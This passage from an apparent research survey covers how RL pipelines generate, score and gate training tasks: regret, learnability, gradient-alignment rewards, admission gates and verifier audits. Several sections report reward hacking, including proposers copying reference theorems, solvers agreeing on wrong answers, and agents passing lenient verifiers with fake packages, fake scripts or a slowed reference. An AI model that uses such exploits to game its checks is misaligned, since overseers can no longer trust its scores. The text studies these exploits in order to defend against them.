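*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates the same problem with mazes. Two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent but require opposite turns. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so the agent can average at most 0 over the pair, and its regret there stays at 1. Ordinary mazes, which it could still learn to solve, have a regret of at most 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore keeps producing T-shaped mazes, and the agent stops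 learning. The proposed remedy holds the agent's behaviour constant on the levels the generator has settled on and starts a new round with the rest. With this remedy, the agent kept learning in tests where the standard method stalled, but repeating the rounds until they cover every level is not practical.

Exact regret also requires the best possible policy, which is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED that estimates regret with a second agent. An adversary builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt it several times. The adversary's reward is

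(antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return)

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, since both agents fail. It does best with mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. On a labyrinth that people designed as a test, protagonists trained this way succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against an adversary that only minimised their return and 0% for those trained on random mazes.

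PAIRED's regret estimate is too low when the antagonist is weak, because a solvable maze that defeats both agents looks impossible. Dennis and colleagues suspected that the antagonist could limit the difficulty of the mazes if it stopped learning. They tried using whichever agent in a group did best on each maze as the antagonist, but this worked less well than keeping the same agent as antagonist.

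Noise makes the estimate too high, because it compares one agent's best attempt with the other's average. If both agents pass a pass-or-fail task with probability p, and the antagonist makes k attempts, the estimate averages

1 − (1 − p)^k − p

This is exactly the average of Absolute Zero's reward with k attempts, so for equally skilled agents, PAIRED's estimate gives no more information about such tasks than a solve rate does. A test with random verdicts can score as well as a hard but useful problem. PAIRED's training can also be unstable. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) made it competitive with later methods mainly by tuning its entropy setting, which controls how varied a policy's choices are.

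Many later methods estimated regret from one agent's own results. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the two most common estimates. One takes the best return so far on a level and subtracts the return that the policy's value network predicts. The other averages the amounts by which results exceed predictions. The paper used 2,500 levels from a robot-navigation simulator, with the policy's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The first estimate rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with how much the policy could still learn from a level. The second correlated weakly with that potential to learn, but was so noisy that it also favoured levels the policy had already mastered. The likely cause is that the value network predicts poorly, since the robot sees little of its surroundings.

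The same experiments included an ideal version of regret, which scored each level by 1 − p and used only levels known to be solvable. It worked well, but without that knowledge the same formula worked badly because it favoured unsolvable levels. Absolute Zero's reward is nearly identical, except that it uses one success in the group as evidence that a task is solvable. For pass-or-fail tasks that a perfect policy always solves, even exact regret depends only on the solve rate, so it can't distinguish between two such tasks with the same rate.

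Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score, learnability:

p(1 − p)

In this score, p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. By default, the method runs the policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels. It produced more robust policies than the regret-based methods in all four test domains. But the score peaks at a 50% success rate, so it gives the coin question the maximum score. This mattered little in the experiments, where outcomes were deterministic and a random generator supplied the levels. A proposer trained on the score could game it just as it could game R-Zero's reward.

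*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models by looking for questions at the difficulty that makes training most efficient. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) uses grid-world agents and measures difficulty only after several episodes of exploration. A task that an agent fails at first but soon works out then no longer counts as too hard, although a task decided by chance, such as a coin toss, would still count as moderately difficult.

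### Training a copy to measure the gain

The most direct way to find out what a task teaches is to train a model on it and test that model. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* with a system called SOAR. It starts with problems that a 3-billion-parameter model failed to solve in 128 attempts, and sets half of them aside for the final test. One copy of the model, the teacher, writes questions and answers, and another copy, the student, trains on them.

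At each step, the teacher writes four groups of 64 questions. The system trains four copies of the student on each group for ten updates, then tests every copy on 64 hard problems from the half available for training. The reward for a group is

(average accuracy of the trained copies) − (accuracy of the student before training)

All 64 questions in the group receive this reward, and the student then returns to its earlier state. The average reward for a coin question is zero because practising it doesn't help the student with the hard problems.

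SOAR also has an advancement criterion, an average reward above one percentage point over the last three steps. When this is met, a trained copy permanently replaces the student, and later gains are measured from the new baseline. One percentage point is less than one extra correct answer out of 64, so a single copy's result would mean little. Averaging over 16 copies and three steps makes the evidence stronger. SOAR also promotes the copy with the median result from the best group, which reduces the chance of promoting one that was merely lucky.

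The researchers also trained teachers with Absolute Zero's solve-rate reward and compared 128 questions from each kind of teacher. They trained new students on the questions together with the hard problems, then gave them 32 attempts at each problem in the final test. Students trained with SOAR's questions solved 19.1% of the test problems from the MATH benchmark at least once, compared with 14.1% for the solve-rate teachers' questions and 9.6% for the hard problems alone. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only three solve-rate teachers, and one of them produced questions that taught almost nothing. The variety of the questions is clearer evidence. On a measure of the number of distinct ideas in each set, the original model scored 35, SOAR's teachers 32 to 35, and the solve-rate teachers 11, a narrowing that resembles the tunnel-vision strategy.

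A grading model judged 36.5% of the answers from SOAR's teachers correct, compared with 55.5% for the solve-rate teachers. Selecting teachers by answer correctness alone would therefore have favored the less useful ones.

A teacher could still learn to write questions that help only with the problems used for its reward. To test for this, the researchers used the questions that had led to promotions to train students for OlympiadBench, which had played no part in the reward. At least part of the gain carried over. These students solved 10.6% or 12.0% of OlympiadBench's hard problems, depending on which benchmark had supplied the reward, compared with 6.9% without the questions.

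The main drawback is the compute required. Each run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or at least 1,500 GPU-hours, for a small model. The reward is also coarse, since it doesn't distinguish which of the 64 questions helped.

### Gradient alignment

*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the same kind of gain without training a copy. A gradient is the direction in the space of model weights that raises a loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. For each proposed task, the method computes the gradient g of the solver's loss on a verified solution. It also computes a reference gradient, g_ref, from solutions to problems that represent the target skill. After a small training step of size η on the task, the loss on the reference problems falls by approximately

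η × (g · g_ref)

The product grows with the length of g as well as its direction, so a proposer could raise it without making the task more relevant. The reward therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1 and applies only to tasks that the solver gets right in some attempts but not all. With one run of each version, the cosine scored 2.3 points higher than the plain product on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics. The product's results peaked partway through the run and then declined.

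The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with the cosine in place of Absolute Zero's reward, using 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw as the reference. Over three runs of each method, average accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.4% on coding benchmarks and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. The coding gain of 1.5 points is about 3.5 times its standard error, but the mathematics gain of 2.7 points is only 1.5 times its standard error because the three runs with the cosine varied widely. Computing the gradients makes each step take about a third longer. When both methods trained for 69 GPU-hours, the gains were 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

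The researchers also built their own version of SOAR. Twenty steps of it took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95. SOAR's final coding accuracy was lower than the untrained model's, but this was a single run that differed from the original method in five ways. The run is therefore better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it works.

The cosine is still only a proxy, because it estimates the effect of imitating a solution, whereas the solver learns by reinforcement. A task with a random test could score well if the solutions the test accepted happened to resemble the reference solutions.

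### When the proposer can see the reference

In a second *CompassPlay* experiment, the proposer exploited the reward more directly, by copying. The experiment used the 3,323 theorems from Self-Guided Self-Play, but the proposer now saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one based on it. The solver's proof of the original theorem supplied the reference gradient, so the easiest way to match that gradient was to submit the same theorem again. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies, meaning their wording overlapped with the original by more than 80%. Under a reward based only on the solve rate, the share had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. An audit at iteration 39 found that 77.5% of the conjectures under the cosine reward were the original theorem with only names and spacing changed.

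The proof checker couldn't prevent this, because a copy of a true theorem is also true. The solve-rate condition didn't prevent it either, since a solver that has proved a theorem once may still fail on other attempts.

The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

J is the fraction of distinct words and symbols that the two statements share, so an exact copy earns nothing. The near-copy rate stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150. The researchers also tested each factor alone and counted how many more theorems the solver had proved than under the solve-rate reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115.

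| Proposer's reward | Near-copies at iteration 115 | Extra theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine alone | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Each row comes from one run, and the differences are small for a set of 3,323 theorems. Even so, the solver trained mostly on copies did no worse than the one trained with the solve-rate reward. Reading a few conjectures would have revealed the copying, but a flat or slightly rising score would not. By iteration 150, the combined reward had led to 2,031 proofs and the solve-rate reward to 2,010, a total the combined reward had reached with 40% fewer GPU-hours.

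The novelty factor compares wording rather than meaning, so a proposer could restate the same theorem in different symbols. At iteration 40 under the combined reward, the wording check flagged 1.5% of conjectures as copies, and a check that first standardised the names flagged 4.5%. The gap was similar under the solve-rate reward (0.5% and 2.5%), so there is little sign that the proposer had learned to disguise copies by then.

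Showing a proposer its target can help, as it did in the original Self-Guided Self-Play, where the Conjecturer saw theorems that the Solver had not yet proved. Copying one of these theorems would usually have earned the Conjecturer nothing, because the Solver would have failed every attempt to prove it. Copying becomes a danger when the model being optimised can see the item that defines its reward and a copy of that item scores well. Sundaram and colleagues kept the hard problems out of the teacher's prompt after finding in early trials that a teacher given sample questions often ended up copying them.

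A model may have seen the reference before, even if the prompt leaves it out. Sundaram and colleagues found that their model solved 60% of MATH's official training problems but only 37% of its test problems. They suspected that it had already seen some of the training problems, so they took their hard problems from the test set. CompassPlay's 32 reference problems came from the training set. Its coding proposer used a different model and wrote programming tasks, so direct copying is unlikely, but a proposer that wrote mathematics problems might be able to reproduce such a reference from memory.

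## Which checks should a generated task or environment pass before training uses it?

Better rewards can steer a proposer towards useful tasks, but a faulty task that reaches training still produces rewards and changes the model's weights. An admission gate is meant to keep such tasks out. The clearest evidence that these gates matter comes from an experiment that switched one off.

### Self-play with and without a gate

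In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one 4-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The system runs each program twice, and a gate admits the task to the training pool only if the program finishes without an error and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, every proposal the system can parse enters the pool.

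The researchers also varied the rewards. A grounded solver earns 1 if its answer matches the program's real output and 0 if it doesn't. A self-consistent solver answers each question 16 times, and an answer that appears k times earns k/16, whether or not it is right. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight further attempts. The system checks those attempts against the real output if the proposer is grounded, and against the output the proposer claimed if it is ungrounded.

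To check whether quirks of Python caused the results, Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a small invented language with 15 operators, in which every valid program returns exactly one integer. They tested seven of the eight possible combinations in each language.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 14% | 53% |
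| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Self-consistent | On | 67% | 63% |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistent | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Self-consistent | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistent | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, all three runs with the gate learned the task, even the one in which neither role's reward used the real output, while all four runs without it fell to almost zero. The runs with and without the gate differed in the same way on tests of two related skills, working out a program's input and writing code.

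The results in the invented language are less extreme. Without the gate, the self-consistent solvers got worse, but the grounded ones stayed near their starting level. That test has only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about four points. The falls to 38% and 18% are clear, but the gains with the gate are less certain.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward they tried is enough without one. The invented language is an exception to the second claim. They attribute this exception to the language having no ambiguous outputs for a gate to reject. Without the gate, the proposer wrote Python programs whose output depended on the order of items in a set, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. Checking answers against one run of such a program gives an unreliable reward. This explains why the grounded solvers stopped learning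 Python, but it explains less well why their accuracy fell from 14% to almost nothing.

### How agreement replaces correctness

A self-consistency reward can work because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose six of 16 answers to a question are "12", which is correct, and the other ten are all different. Each correct answer gets a reward of 6/16 and each wrong one gets 1/16, so the update makes the correct answer more likely without needing a reference answer. But if the six matching answers were wrong, the update would reinforce the mistake by just as much.

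If a program has no stable output, there is no correct answer for the attempts to converge on. Each update instead makes the most common answer more common. Once all 16 attempts agree, each earns a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer changes the solver. A solver that gave one fixed answer to every question in training would earn the maximum reward.

Pu and colleagues track this with the gap between the agreement reward and the solver's real accuracy. In the ungated Python runs with a self-consistent solver, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps. The solver's answers nearly always agreed with each other but were nearly always wrong, so the reward curve alone would have suggested that training was succeeding.

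Without a gate, a self-consistent solver collapsed sooner in Python when the proposer was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more quickly. However, they also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. The paradox is a tentative finding because the Python comparison rests on one pair of runs that both ended near zero, and in the invented language the run with the grounded proposer ended with the higher score, 38% against 18%. The runs do show that a better-informed proposer can't keep a self-consistent solver from collapsing. With the gate on, the same pairing reached 67% in Python.

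### A gate that leaks

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that lets in each failing program with a fixed probability. They tried seven probabilities from 0 to 100%, using an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistent solver.

Trouble first appeared at a leak of 5%, where the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the Python output test fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak of 20%, but it was 0.4% at 40%.

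A broader average over several kinds of problem hid this collapse. At a 40% leak the average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, and it fell below that value only at a 70% leak. Comparing the average with its starting value would have suggested that the model had learned little, when it had lost the skill it was practising. Comparing it with the 61.9% reached under the strict gate would have exposed the problem.

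The 40% threshold probably doesn't carry over to other systems, because a leak rate isn't the share of faulty tasks in the pool. If a fraction b of proposals is faulty and the gate lets in a fraction ε of those, the faulty share of what it admits is

εb / (1 − b + εb)

With a leak rate of ε = 0.4, faulty tasks make up 9% of the pool if one proposal in five is faulty and 62% if four in five are. The pool can therefore get worse as the proposer deteriorates, even if the leak rate stays constant. Pu and colleagues believe that such feedback explains why self-play is so sensitive to faulty tasks. For contrast, they cite work on a fixed set of tasks, where a verifier with up to 15% wrong labels gave most of the benefit of a perfect one.

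Another run, which used a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak, casts doubt on the exact thresholds. Its accuracy was 42.0% at step 450 and 48.1% at step 500, compared with 67.4% and 68.6% for a run that stayed strict. A 5% leak from the start had barely reduced accuracy, so either a late leak is worse than an early one or single runs vary by 20 points or more. The experiments also cover only one small model predicting the outputs of short programs.

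In the strictest run, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks arrived, improved slowly until about step 440 by practising old ones, and then stalled. Fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the pool late in the run, but the validity check was probably not the reason. If it had been rejecting the other 99%, a 20% leak would have raised the admitted share to about 20%, but the share stayed flat. Pu and colleagues attribute the low share to the separate requirement that a task be of suitable difficulty for the solver. They recommend keeping the validity check strict and either adding tasks from outside or changing the curriculum.

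### Building an environment around its answer

Running a program twice takes little compute, and the test works because Python determines the right answer. An agent's environment is harder to check because its instructions, files, tools and verifier have to be consistent with each other. A fault in any of them can make a good attempt fail or a bad one pass. Some pipelines reduce this risk by establishing the answer before writing the task.

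*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) starts with a program that generates a complete and correct hidden world, such as a shop's customers, products and transactions. The program writes this world to ordinary data files, then damages the files, for example by duplicating or deleting records, and logs the damage. The agent has to repair the damage, and the undamaged world is the answer key.

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) begins with a blueprint of the solution. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in Asia are "hitting the mark this quarter". The blueprint specifies which records the agent must filter, which company policy sets the standard, and which misleading records the environment should contain, including a similar policy for a different measure. Once the database exists, the system applies the blueprint's steps to it and finds that 78 of 96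 deliveries, or 81.25%, arrived on time, below the required 90%. This avoids relying on a number that a language model made up before the data existed.

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write each environment as a program, then tests the program's behaviour. One model calls the environment's tools, sometimes with deliberately invalid requests such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another reads the tool's code, the result and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved properly. An environment passes if its tools behave properly in at least 85 of 100 such rounds, and 191 environments passed. Each environment costs about $1 to build, three-quarters of which pays for these tests.

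An 85% threshold can still let serious faults through. Agents in a pilot study took about 15 steps per task, and if each tool call went wrong independently 15% of the time, only 9% of 15-step attempts would avoid every fault. Faults probably cluster in a few tools instead, so many tasks work perfectly while others are impossible. A task that depends on a broken tool needs its own test.

### Running a solution and attacking the verifier

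The usual test for a whole task is to run a reference solution. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) admits an environment only if its reference solution earns full reward under the generated tests. Each of the four generation methods it compared created between 194 and 210 task directories (folders holding a candidate environment's files) to get 100 accepted environments.

Running a reference solution reveals missing files and contradictory instructions, but not a verifier that is too lenient, because a test that accepts everything also accepts the reference. It can also miss a misunderstanding that the solution and the tests share, which is a risk when one model writes both.

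Hu and colleagues designed their eight gates with such gaps in mind.

| Gate | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Exploit resistance | Fourteen ways of cheating, such as submitting nothing or copying the input, all score zero |
| Solver agreement | Two separately written solvers produce identical output |
| Role independence | The solvers, the verifier and the progress scorer share no code |
| Reward causality | Damaging the work that a part of the reward measures lowers that part |
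| Progress validity | Partly finished work scores between 0 and 1, and destroying finished work lowers the score |
| Metamorphic invariance | Harmless rewrites of a correct output keep their grade, and outdated outputs fail |
| Six-seed diversity | Six random seeds produce six different worlds |
| Public-contract hygiene | The agent's files and instructions contain no answers or verifier code |

If the two solvers disagree, the system treats the task description as ambiguous and rejects the environment. In all, 1,170 environments passed the eight gates. A policy in training could still find a way to cheat that the gates don't check for.

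There is little direct evidence that such careful verification improves training. Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on their environments with a pass-or-fail reward, and its average score on the main benchmark was 0.25, the same as before training. With verifiers that a language model had written from the agent's view of the task, the score was 0.24. The tasks were so hard that the model learned little from a pass-or-fail reward in either case. Its score rose to 0.29 only when they also rewarded partial progress.

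### How many environments survive

A large audit of finished environments suggests that weak verifiers are the most common fault. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines TMax, a public collection of 14,399 environments for agents that work in a command-line terminal. The language model GPT-5.4 read each environment's instructions, set-up files and verifier without running anything. It classified 35.8% of the environments as clean and 40.4% as having a verifier that was too weak. Two other collections had lower clean rates, at 10.1% and 3.3%.

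GPT-5.4 then tried each clean task twice, and the researchers dropped those it failed both times. About 3,500 environments remained, or 24% of the original collection.

| Source of tasks | Before checks | After checks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax, filtered by Yao and colleagues | 14,399 | about 3,500 | 24% |
| Envs-FORGE and its three comparison methods | 194–210 task directories | 100 | about 50% |
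| AutoGym, harder office tasks | 350 | 280 | 80% |
| AutoGym, easier office tasks | 350 | 297 | 85% |
| AutoGym, reasoning about time | 100 | 92 | 92% |

These shares don't show which pipeline is better, because stricter checks keep fewer tasks. AutoGym also repairs faulty tasks before counting the survivors, whereas Yao and colleagues only discard them.

Some of the faults that Yao and colleagues found let agents earn reward without doing the task, while others denied reward for correct work. In one task, the agent had to reproduce the behaviour of a program that compares software versions. The supplied program was broken and reported success for every input, so an agent earned full reward with a replacement that did the same. In another, the agent had to recover text from a video, but the correct text was in a file it could open. Other verifiers rejected correct work. One required 0.664815,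 although the formula in the instructions gives 0.664799, and another failed a working program because its source code didn't contain a particular function name.

The audit is less reliable when it passes an environment than when it fails one. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 120 of the environments without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed with the first verdict on 94 of the 105 environments judged faulty, but on only 6 of the 15 judged clean. Fifteen is a small sample, so the true rate of agreement on clean environments could be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds. The two trial attempts remove many impossible tasks, but they can't remove tasks with lenient verifiers, because those are easier to pass. The faults left in the final set are therefore more likely to reward bad work than to punish good work.

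Filtering helped, though less than one might expect from the number of faults. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 12.5% on four benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training raised this to 17.7% with 3,500 random TMax environments and to 19.4% with the filtered set. The random environments therefore produced three-quarters of the filtered set's gain, and the full method also penalised repeated commands, which may explain part of the rest. In a separate comparison across models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, gains from the filtered set were on average 106% larger than those from the full collection on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. The scores for the full collection came from its creators' report, so small differences in set-up may have contributed.

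Most of TMax appears to be faulty, yet models still learn from it, without the collapse seen in self-play. One likely reason is that TMax is a fixed collection, so a faulty task can't lead a proposer to write more like it. Another likely reason is that its verifiers, though flawed, check something outside the policy's own answers.

### Overlap with the benchmarks

A pipeline also needs to check that its tasks don't repeat the benchmarks later used to measure progress. Hu and colleagues found no eight-word sequence shared by their environments and any of their four test sets. They also measured how similar each test task's wording was to that of the closest training task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.13 for two of the benchmarks and 0.22 for the main one, compared with about 0.25 and 0.28 between tasks within the same benchmark.

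These checks rule out copied text, but not a training task that has the same structure as a test task in different words. This matters here because the researchers built their environments to cover the main benchmark's seven subject areas.

### What a pass-rate band selects

Many pipelines finish by measuring difficulty and keeping only the tasks whose pass rate falls within a band. *ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) builds each task at four sizes, with the same instructions but increasing amounts of data to search. After a reference solution and a separate audit confirm that the task works, a strong model attempts each size eight times. The pipeline keeps a task only if its pass rate is above 0 and below 0.8 at every size, or one to six successes out of eight. The final set has 215 tasks.

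The next table shows how often a task would survive if its true pass rate were the same at all four sizes and every attempt were independent.

| True pass rate | Within the band at one size | Within the band at all four |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 83% | 48% |
| 50% | 96% | 85% |
| 80% | 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 19% | 0.1% |

The band strongly favours tasks that are moderately difficult for the model attempting them. In *ProgAgent*, that model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the models in training were Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The band therefore shows that a task is possible and not trivial, but not that it suits the learner. Pass rates also depend on the tools. When DeepSeek V4 Pro called tools one at a time, the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% at the smallest size to 42% at the largest, but the share stayed above 90% when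 it could call them from within a program.

A task's pass rate doesn't show why attempts fail. Suppose that of 1,000 candidate tasks, 600 are sound but so easy that the model always solves them, 300 are sound and solved half the time, and 100 have ambiguous instructions that the model interprets as intended half the time. A filter that keeps only tasks with intermediate pass rates could remove the 600 easy tasks and keep about 96% of the others. The ambiguous tasks would then make up 25% of the set instead of 10%.

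The lower limit on pass rate removes tasks that no attempt passes, but an impossible task can still meet it if the verifier is too lenient. If the verifier wrongly accepts a quarter of the attempts at such a task, the measured pass rate is 25%, well inside the band.

AutoGym gives direct evidence that broken tasks can look hard. Noronha and colleagues measured difficulty before and after three rounds of repair, and called a task hard if Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.30 over eight attempts. Hard tasks fell from 57% of 350 (about 200) to 39% of 280 (109). Easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143, even though 70 tasks had left the set, so repair must have made at least 38 tasks easy, apart from any that changed category by chance. Those tasks had seemed harder because of mistakes in the environment, the answer or the verifier.

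A lower limit on pass rate also discards good tasks when there are few attempts. If a model solves a sound task 30% of the time, it has a 49% chance of failing both of the two attempts that Yao and colleagues allowed. With eight attempts, the chance of failing them all is 6%. Having a tested solution makes it safer to keep tasks that the model never solves. In a sample of 92 environments from *TEV*, Gemini 3.6 Flash solved only 40% within eight attempts. A pass-rate band would have removed the rest, but two independent solvers had already shown that each was solvable.

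### Hardening a verifier by attacking it

A pipeline can also repair a lenient verifier instead of discarding the task. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how common lenient verifiers are by telling three leading models to pass 1,968 terminal tasks from five benchmarks without really solving them. The models cheated on 323 tasks (16%), even though they could not see the verifiers.

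Many of these tasks had several separate weaknesses. One asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a fake process, or by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would have left the others open.

One method repairs verifiers in a loop with three roles. A hacker, which can read the verifier's code, gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the verifier to block that exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver passes. The loop stops when the hacker fails or after ten rounds. Fixes to shared code also apply to the other tasks that use it.

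Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer, then tested the repaired verifiers against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | No hints | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench (77 tasks) | Known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench (77 tasks) | No hints | 39% | 17% |

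In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors. Its tasks share one verifier, so the researchers tested only one task, and the 0% attack success rate is for a single, thoroughly repaired verifier. Terminal Bench tasks each have their own tests, which probably explains why shared fixes helped less there. More than a third of Terminal Bench attacks with known exploits still worked.

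Access to the verifier's code helped hackers find less obvious weaknesses. KernelBench measures how much faster the agent's code is than a reference version. One hacker with access slowed down the reference and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts on the same task without access to the verifier's code, no hacker found this exploit.

Repairs can also make a verifier too strict. On KernelBench, the researchers saved computing time by using a reference solution in place of the solver. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, and the check missed the error because the reference solution didn't use that method. The loop also skips the harder tasks, those the solver can't solve in four tries, even though Roth and colleagues found that models generally take more shortcuts on harder tasks.

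The attackers in these tests were told to cheat, and no policy was trained against the repaired verifiers. The attacks that still worked were probably concentrated on a few tasks. If so, most verifiers would be safe, but a policy in training could reliably exploit the rest.

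## How do staged RL pipelines decide that a stage is finished?

Some methods have a rule for deciding when a policy has practised a stage's tasks enough. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* and *STAGE*, for example, use plateau tests. But a detailed account of one complete pipeline gives a basis for stopping or for choosing a checkpoint in only four of the eight stages. Two of these used benchmark scores, one used a step budget, and one depended on the available computing time.

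### Eight stages and how they ended

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a public base model with 106 billion parameters. The team began with a stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. They then ran seven stages of reinforcement learning, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint.

| Stage | Source of the reward | What ended it or picked the checkpoint | Gain on a target benchmark |
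|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | No rule stated | +5.3 (GPQA, science questions) |
| Coding | Tests run on the code | Peak benchmark score, at step 33 | +7.3 (LiveCodeBench) |
| Instruction following | Programs and a model judge | Budget of 90 steps | +14.0 (IFBench) |
| General agent | Programs that check a database | Step 68, no rule stated | +7.8 (MCP-Atlas) |
| Coding agent | Tests run on the finished work | Available computing time | +2.2 (SWE-bench Verified) |
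| Search agent | Model judge | 40 steps, no rule stated | +3.0 (BrowseComp) |
| Human preferences | Learned reward model | Iteration 29, no rule stated | +6.0 (Arena-Hard, hard prompts) |

The stages run from basic skills to advanced ones, and broadly from rewards that are hard to game to ones that are easy to game. The learned reward model comes last so that the policy spends less time optimising against it. Instruction following comes early, even though a model judges it, because the policy could already meet most of the judge's criteria and had little room to exploit it.

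The team used held-out evidence most clearly in supervised fine-tuning. They trained for three passes through the data, and the training loss dropped with each pass. But scores on held-out benchmarks levelled off during the first pass, so the team took a checkpoint from the middle of the run instead of the last one, which had the lowest training loss.

Early in the coding stage, 11–28% of the attempts in each batch hit the 64,000-token limit and were excluded from the update. At step 23 the team doubled the limit, and the average reward began rising again, from 0.34 to 0.42 in eleven steps. A plateau test at step 23 might have ended the stage because of the token limit, while the policy could still improve. The team used the LiveCodeBench score both to choose the final checkpoint and to report the stage's gain, which slightly overstates the gain.

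In the instruction-following stage, the reward was still rising when the 90 steps ran out. Chang and colleagues also report that the coding-agent stage ended when the computing time ran out, before the policy had converged. Neither ending depended on a test of skill, so neither could certify a skill the policy lacks, but the next stage still starts from the resulting policy.

The held-out score tracked in the last stage is weaker evidence than its name suggests. It used new prompts but the same reward model that the policy was training against, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model could have raised it too. The 6-point gain is better evidence because a different model judged it.

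### The general-agent stage

The general-agent stage teaches the policy to plan and use tools. Its tasks came from a public collection of 10,000 tasks across 1,000 synthetic environments. Each environment has a database and about 35 tools that read or change it. In one task, the agent must create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks, and a program then checks whether the database contains the right playlist.

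Chang and colleagues first removed tasks that neither a strong teacher model nor the starting policy ever completed, since these might be impossible. They then removed tasks that the policy always failed or reliably solved, which left about 2,000. During training, they also applied a filter like DAPO's.

The team tracked the policy's score on held-out tasks from the same collection. This score rose together with the training reward up to step 68, so memorisation of the training tasks is unlikely to explain the improvement. But a policy that had learned quirks common to these synthetic environments would also do well on the held-out tasks. Outside benchmarks are a better test of general tool use. The success rate rose from 35.0% to 42.8% on MCP-Atlas, which uses real tool servers, and from 74.0% to 83.8% on simulated customer-service conversations for a shop.

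MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks, so the first gain is too large to be sampling noise. Both gains are measured against the checkpoint from before the stage, so they show that the policy improved during the stage, but not whether 68 steps was the right length or whether another kind of agent training would have done as well.

The search stage had a stricter filter, meant to keep the policy from answering without searching. The team removed every question that the policy answered correctly at least once in eight attempts without tools, which was about a quarter of the candidates. It then kept only questions that the policy solved in one to three of eight attempts with tools. The team also dropped an earlier reward bonus for correctly formatted answers after the policy learned to collect it by guessing.

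### A threshold that moves the starting point

In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) build explicit rules into the training method. Their agents do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and buy products on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The only reward comes at the end of a task, so a policy that rarely finishes long tasks has little to learn from. The method starts the policy near the end of a known successful attempt and gradually moves the starting point earlier.

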